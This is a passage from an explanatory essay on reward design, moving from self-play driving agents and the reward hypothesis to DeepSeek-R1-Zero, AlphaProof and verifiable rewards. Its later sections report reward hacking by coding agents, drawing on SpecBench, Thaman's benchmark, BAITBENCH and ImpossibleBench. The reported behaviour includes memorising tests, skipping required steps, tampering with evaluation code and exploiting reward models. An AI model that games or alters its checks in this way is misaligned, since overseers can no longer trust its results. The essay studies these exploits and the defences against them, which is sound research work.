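The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of driving, so scale may explain some of the gap. Other failures came from how the reward defined the rules. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the crossing, and penalised cars for touching it. Some cars learned to swerve around the line into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. In most of the others, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which was legal in training but counted as a violation in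 CARLA. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its red-light reward was apparently very similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The team also tested whether the cars followed rules that were not part of the reward. In 63 scenarios, a car on a side road should have yielded to one on a main road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. When the team hid the stop lines from the network, its behaviour changed in only one scenario. The cars had evidently learned to avoid each other without learning who had the right of way. At crosswalks, they stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time.

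Self-play provides no incentive to correct this, because two copies that share a habit can drive safely together even if the habit is illegal. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play have been in versions of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably *general-sum*, meaning that all drivers can gain or lose together. The equilibrium that self-play reaches therefore matters. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria, but a car that has learned one is dangerous on roads where people follow the other.

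Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They address it with a small amount of human driving data rather than more reward terms and randomisation, which they consider brittle and labour-intensive. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly rewards a policy for behaving as a model of human drivers predicts. AlphaStar's designers used imitation in much the same way, and it has the same drawback in driving. *TerraZero* (2026) cautions that an earlier method of this kind ties the policy to recorded human behaviour and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it.

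*SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards, which makes the simulated traffic more varied but means designers must choose more reward terms. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage in self-play over training a single car, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Driving may therefore depend less on self-play than chess and Go do, since the other traffic in a simulator doesn't have to match the learner's skill exactly.

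### Whether a single number can be enough

All of these systems combine their aims into a *scalar* reward, a single number. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, even if a squirrel's only goal were to avoid hunger, it would have to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals.

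Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, arguing that an agent with several aims should keep a separate score for each so that it can adapt when priorities change, and that building a powerful system to maximise one number risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. Knox and colleagues note that, with such methods, a change in fuel prices would only require new weights for a driving agent. Gigaflow already has some of this flexibility, because its network learns to drive under many different weights. But a car with separate scores still needs a rule for choosing between aims when they conflict.

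The two papers partly address different questions. A single reward could be enough to train a skilled driver but still give it the wrong priorities. Whether a suitable reward exists is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what the reward can be based on.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a car drives along road A and then road B, and may keep left on both or right on both but may not switch sides. No such reward can give both consistent policies 10 and both inconsistent ones less. Each pair of policies collects the same four rewards (left on A, right on A, left on B and right on B), so if the consistent pair totals 20, the inconsistent pair does too, and at least one inconsistent policy earns 10 or more. The problem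 disappears if the state also records which side the car used on road A.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists. The conditions apply to a person's preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles between them. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. A reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions.

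The risk calculation above relies on *continuity*, one of the standard axioms. It requires that if arriving is better than staying parked and staying parked is better than crashing, some probability of arriving makes driving exactly as good as staying parked. Someone who believes no trip is worth any risk of a fatal crash violates this axiom, and no finite penalty can represent that view. Most people accept a small risk whenever they drive, so continuity is probably not the main obstacle for driving.

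The theorem assumes a complete set of preferences, and nobody has one for driving. Such a set would have to rank every mixture of delay, discomfort, lawbreaking and injury, and someone would have to decide whose preferences count when passengers and pedestrians disagree. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which has worked for some outcomes. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues found no comparable figure for a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

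Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a program would still have to measure what each weight applies to. Sisask and colleagues want their cars to yield at stop lines and could choose a penalty for not yielding, but they have not yet found a general way for a program to tell whether a car has yielded.

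## Checkable results as rewards for language models and agents

A program can easily check whether the answer to an equation is 42, though it may have trouble judging whether a car has yielded. Developers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use such easy checks to recreate part of the board-game setting. The model writes a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, and a *verifier*, a program that checks finished answers, marks it right or wrong. The verifier can compare a mathematical answer with a known one or run code on a set of test cases. As in chess, nobody has to assign a value to the intermediate steps.

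### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain, they started from a model that had so far learned only to predict text. They skipped the usual next stage, imitating worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward was

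reward = accuracy + format

with equal weight on both terms. Accuracy depended on the verifier, and format on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Training then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

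Training makes answers with a positive *advantage* A more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), is a simpler variant of PPO, which OpenAI Five used. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a value function.

Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format, and that accuracy is worth 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format reward raises every answer's total equally, so it cancels out. If four answers are correct, the mean accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73:

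| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If the model always or never solves a question, each reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question, just as an agent learns nothing from losing every game. A question it solves 1% of the time is nearly as bad, since only about 15% of groups will contain a correct answer. In self-play, the opponent's strength adjusts automatically, but here somebody has to supply questions of suitable difficulty.

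R1-Zero's training gives every part of an answer the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the correct result, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. AlphaZero's search provided a separate target for each move, but R1-Zero had to average over many answers to learn which steps help.

This was enough to raise R1-Zero's accuracy during training from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Its answers became longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, although it received no reward for doing so.

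R1-Zero needed its starting accuracy of 15.6% to learn from this reward. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even random games of chess have results. A language model that wrote random text would almost never solve a competition problem, so the answers in nearly every group would earn the same reward and the model would have nothing to learn from. R1-Zero got its first correct answers from learning to predict human text, much as AlphaStar first learned to play competently from human games.

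R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The verifier did not penalize either problem because it scored answers on correctness.

### AlphaProof

A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the number will reward it. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, avoids this because its *kernel*, a small checking program, verifies every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe it as inspired by AlphaZero. The two settings correspond closely:

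| Chess | Lean |
|---|---|
| Position | The statements still to prove and the available assumptions |
| Move | A *tactic*, a command that carries out a step of the proof |
| Rules for legal moves | Lean rejects tactics that do not work |
| Checkmate | The kernel accepts the complete proof |

For example, one tactic splits the task of proving "P and Q" into proving P and proving Q. A neural network suggests tactics and predicts how many more the proof needs, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's tries out the suggested tactics.

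AlphaProof does not use a plain win-loss reward. Each tactic costs 1 point, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into branches, only the longest counts. If one tactic splits a statement into a part that takes two more tactics and a part that takes five, the return is −(1 + 5) = −6, although the whole proof has eight tactics. For use in the search, AlphaProof converts a predicted return V into

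Q = γ^(−V − 1)

With γ = 0.99, a return of −6 becomes 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A reward of 1 for winning on the sixth move would have the same value under ordinary discounting, so the search in effect looks for an early win.

A program learning mathematics needs many different problems, whereas chess has one starting position. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then trained on its own attempts at the translated problems.

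For each attempt, the training system picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove it. False statements were still useful because AlphaProof could succeed by disproving them. The system favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had recently solved on some attempts but not others. This addresses GRPO's difficulty with questions that a model always or never solves.

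The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. AlphaZero also learned from the losing side of each game, but a proof attempt that runs out of time is not quite a loss, because the statement may still be provable.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again on hundreds of thousands of variations of the problem itself, such as simpler or more general versions. Hubert and colleagues tested it on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

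| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold, though each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of extra training.

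Other systems that write Lean proofs have since gone further. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two of them solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and another, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a Lean statement, but it cannot check whether the statement has the intended meaning. Suppose a translator mistakenly writes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and Lean will accept a proof of whatever the problem asks. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected contradictory assumptions like this and false statements in a widely used set of test problems.

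Their own translation system produced a correct Lean version for 60% of 50 representative IMO problems. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. These errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise, but they matter to a user who wants the original problem solved. Experts therefore wrote the Lean statements for the 2024 IMO by hand, and they tried for the whole first day to translate one combinatorics problem without success.

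### Tests that only approximate the goal

Most software has no complete formal specification. Developers test it on a limited number of cases, and a program can pass every test and still fail in use.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results can overstate a program's quality. It gave coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For example, if a program passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones (invented figures), the gap between the two pass rates is 38 percentage points.

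The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained even for the strongest models. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, which usually means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. Some of their cases fit that definition, including a supposed compiler that had memorised the tests. In others, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, which could be a mistake rather than an exploit. The gap therefore does not show how often agents exploit tests.

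Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploitation more directly. He gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, each of which had an honest solution as well as possible shortcuts, such as skipping a required step. He then used records of the models' actions to identify the runs in which they took a shortcut. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
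|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, so the difference between them must come from later training. V3 learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from the verifier's rewards. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but V3's examples may also have taught it habits that R1-Zero had no chance to learn. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training also included reinforcement learning, but Thaman recorded no exploits by it on the standard tasks. A verifier's reward does not seem to make exploitation inevitable, at least when developers combine it with other training.

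The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) classified 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, but every task contained a planted shortcut. Neither figure estimates how often agents exploit checks in ordinary work.

More capable models may exploit tests either more or less, depending on what one measures. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which used coding tasks that no honest program could pass, found that stronger models generally cheated more. These findings are compatible because a better programmer needs fewer shortcuts when an honest solution exists, and may also be better at finding a shortcut when none does.

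### Rubrics bring the weights back

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no verifier because there is no single correct answer for a program to compare the output with. Developers can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and have another language model grade the output against it.

A rubric for summaries might give 5 points for making no false claims, 3 for covering the main findings and 2 for plain language. A plainly written summary that is accurate but leaves out a finding scores 7, and an equally plain one that is complete but contains an error scores 5. Swapping the weights for accuracy and coverage reverses the scores. As with Shannon's penalty for isolated pawns, the ranking depends on the chosen weights.

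DeepSeek faced a similar choice when it turned R1-Zero's method into a product, R1. To discourage mixed languages, Guo and colleagues added the proportion of words in the intended language to the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 for accuracy and has 70% of its words in that language. It scores 1.7, while a wrong answer entirely in that language scores 1.0. If the language term counted four times as much, the wrong answer would score higher, 4.0 to 3.8. The term they used slightly reduced R1's performance, but Guo and colleagues kept it because people found the answers easier to read.

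For general requests, they used *reward models*, neural networks trained on examples to score answers. One learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, and another learned to score safety from 106,000 labelled examples. Nobody has to choose a weight for each quality by hand, but such a model still trades one quality against another, and the trade-offs are harder to inspect.

The last stage of training, which introduced these reward models, raised R1's AlpacaEval score from 62% to 88% but hardly changed its mathematics score. AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well people would like a model's answers. R1 therefore seems to have learned something from the reward models that the verifier's reward had left out. However, Guo and colleagues used the reward models for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training R1 could learn to exploit the reward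 models' errors.

### Actions that can affect the score

A flawed test can reward the wrong program, and the agent may also be able to change the test itself. In chess, a move can change the position but not the rules that determine the result or the program that applies them. Even the odd strategies of game-playing agents stay within these limits. For example, an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early won a legal game under the rules that KataGo had trained on.

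An agent with access to a computer can edit files and run commands, and the program that scores its work may be on the same computer. If the agent can alter the scoring, it can earn the reward without reaching the goal, even when the reward was designed for the right goal. In Thaman's tests, tampering with the evaluation was among o3's most common kinds of exploit.

The reward in chess is safe from tampering because no move can change how the game is scored. The number of possible actions matters much less. AlphaProof can write almost any text as a tactic, so it has far more possible actions than a chess player, but Lean's kernel still determines whether the proof is valid. DeepMind also checked every finished proof separately with the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

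### Stronger verifiers

Developers can make other tasks more like chess by protecting the scoring and improving the checks. DeepSeek scored mathematics and code with fixed rules instead of reward models because it had found that models learned to exploit reward models during large-scale training.

Thaman tested several protections together, including stricter checks, less access to files and scoring that agents could not modify. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 13 models' rates on standard tasks average only about 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes other versions of the tasks.) Instructions to agents seem to help less. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

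These protections address known exploits, but Thaman expects models to find subtler ones as they improve. Hidden tests have a similar limit. They can reveal that a program fits only the visible tests, but once developers use their results as a reward, the model is trained to pass the hidden tests too. A larger and more varied set is harder to pass without writing a working program, though for most software no set of tests covers every case.
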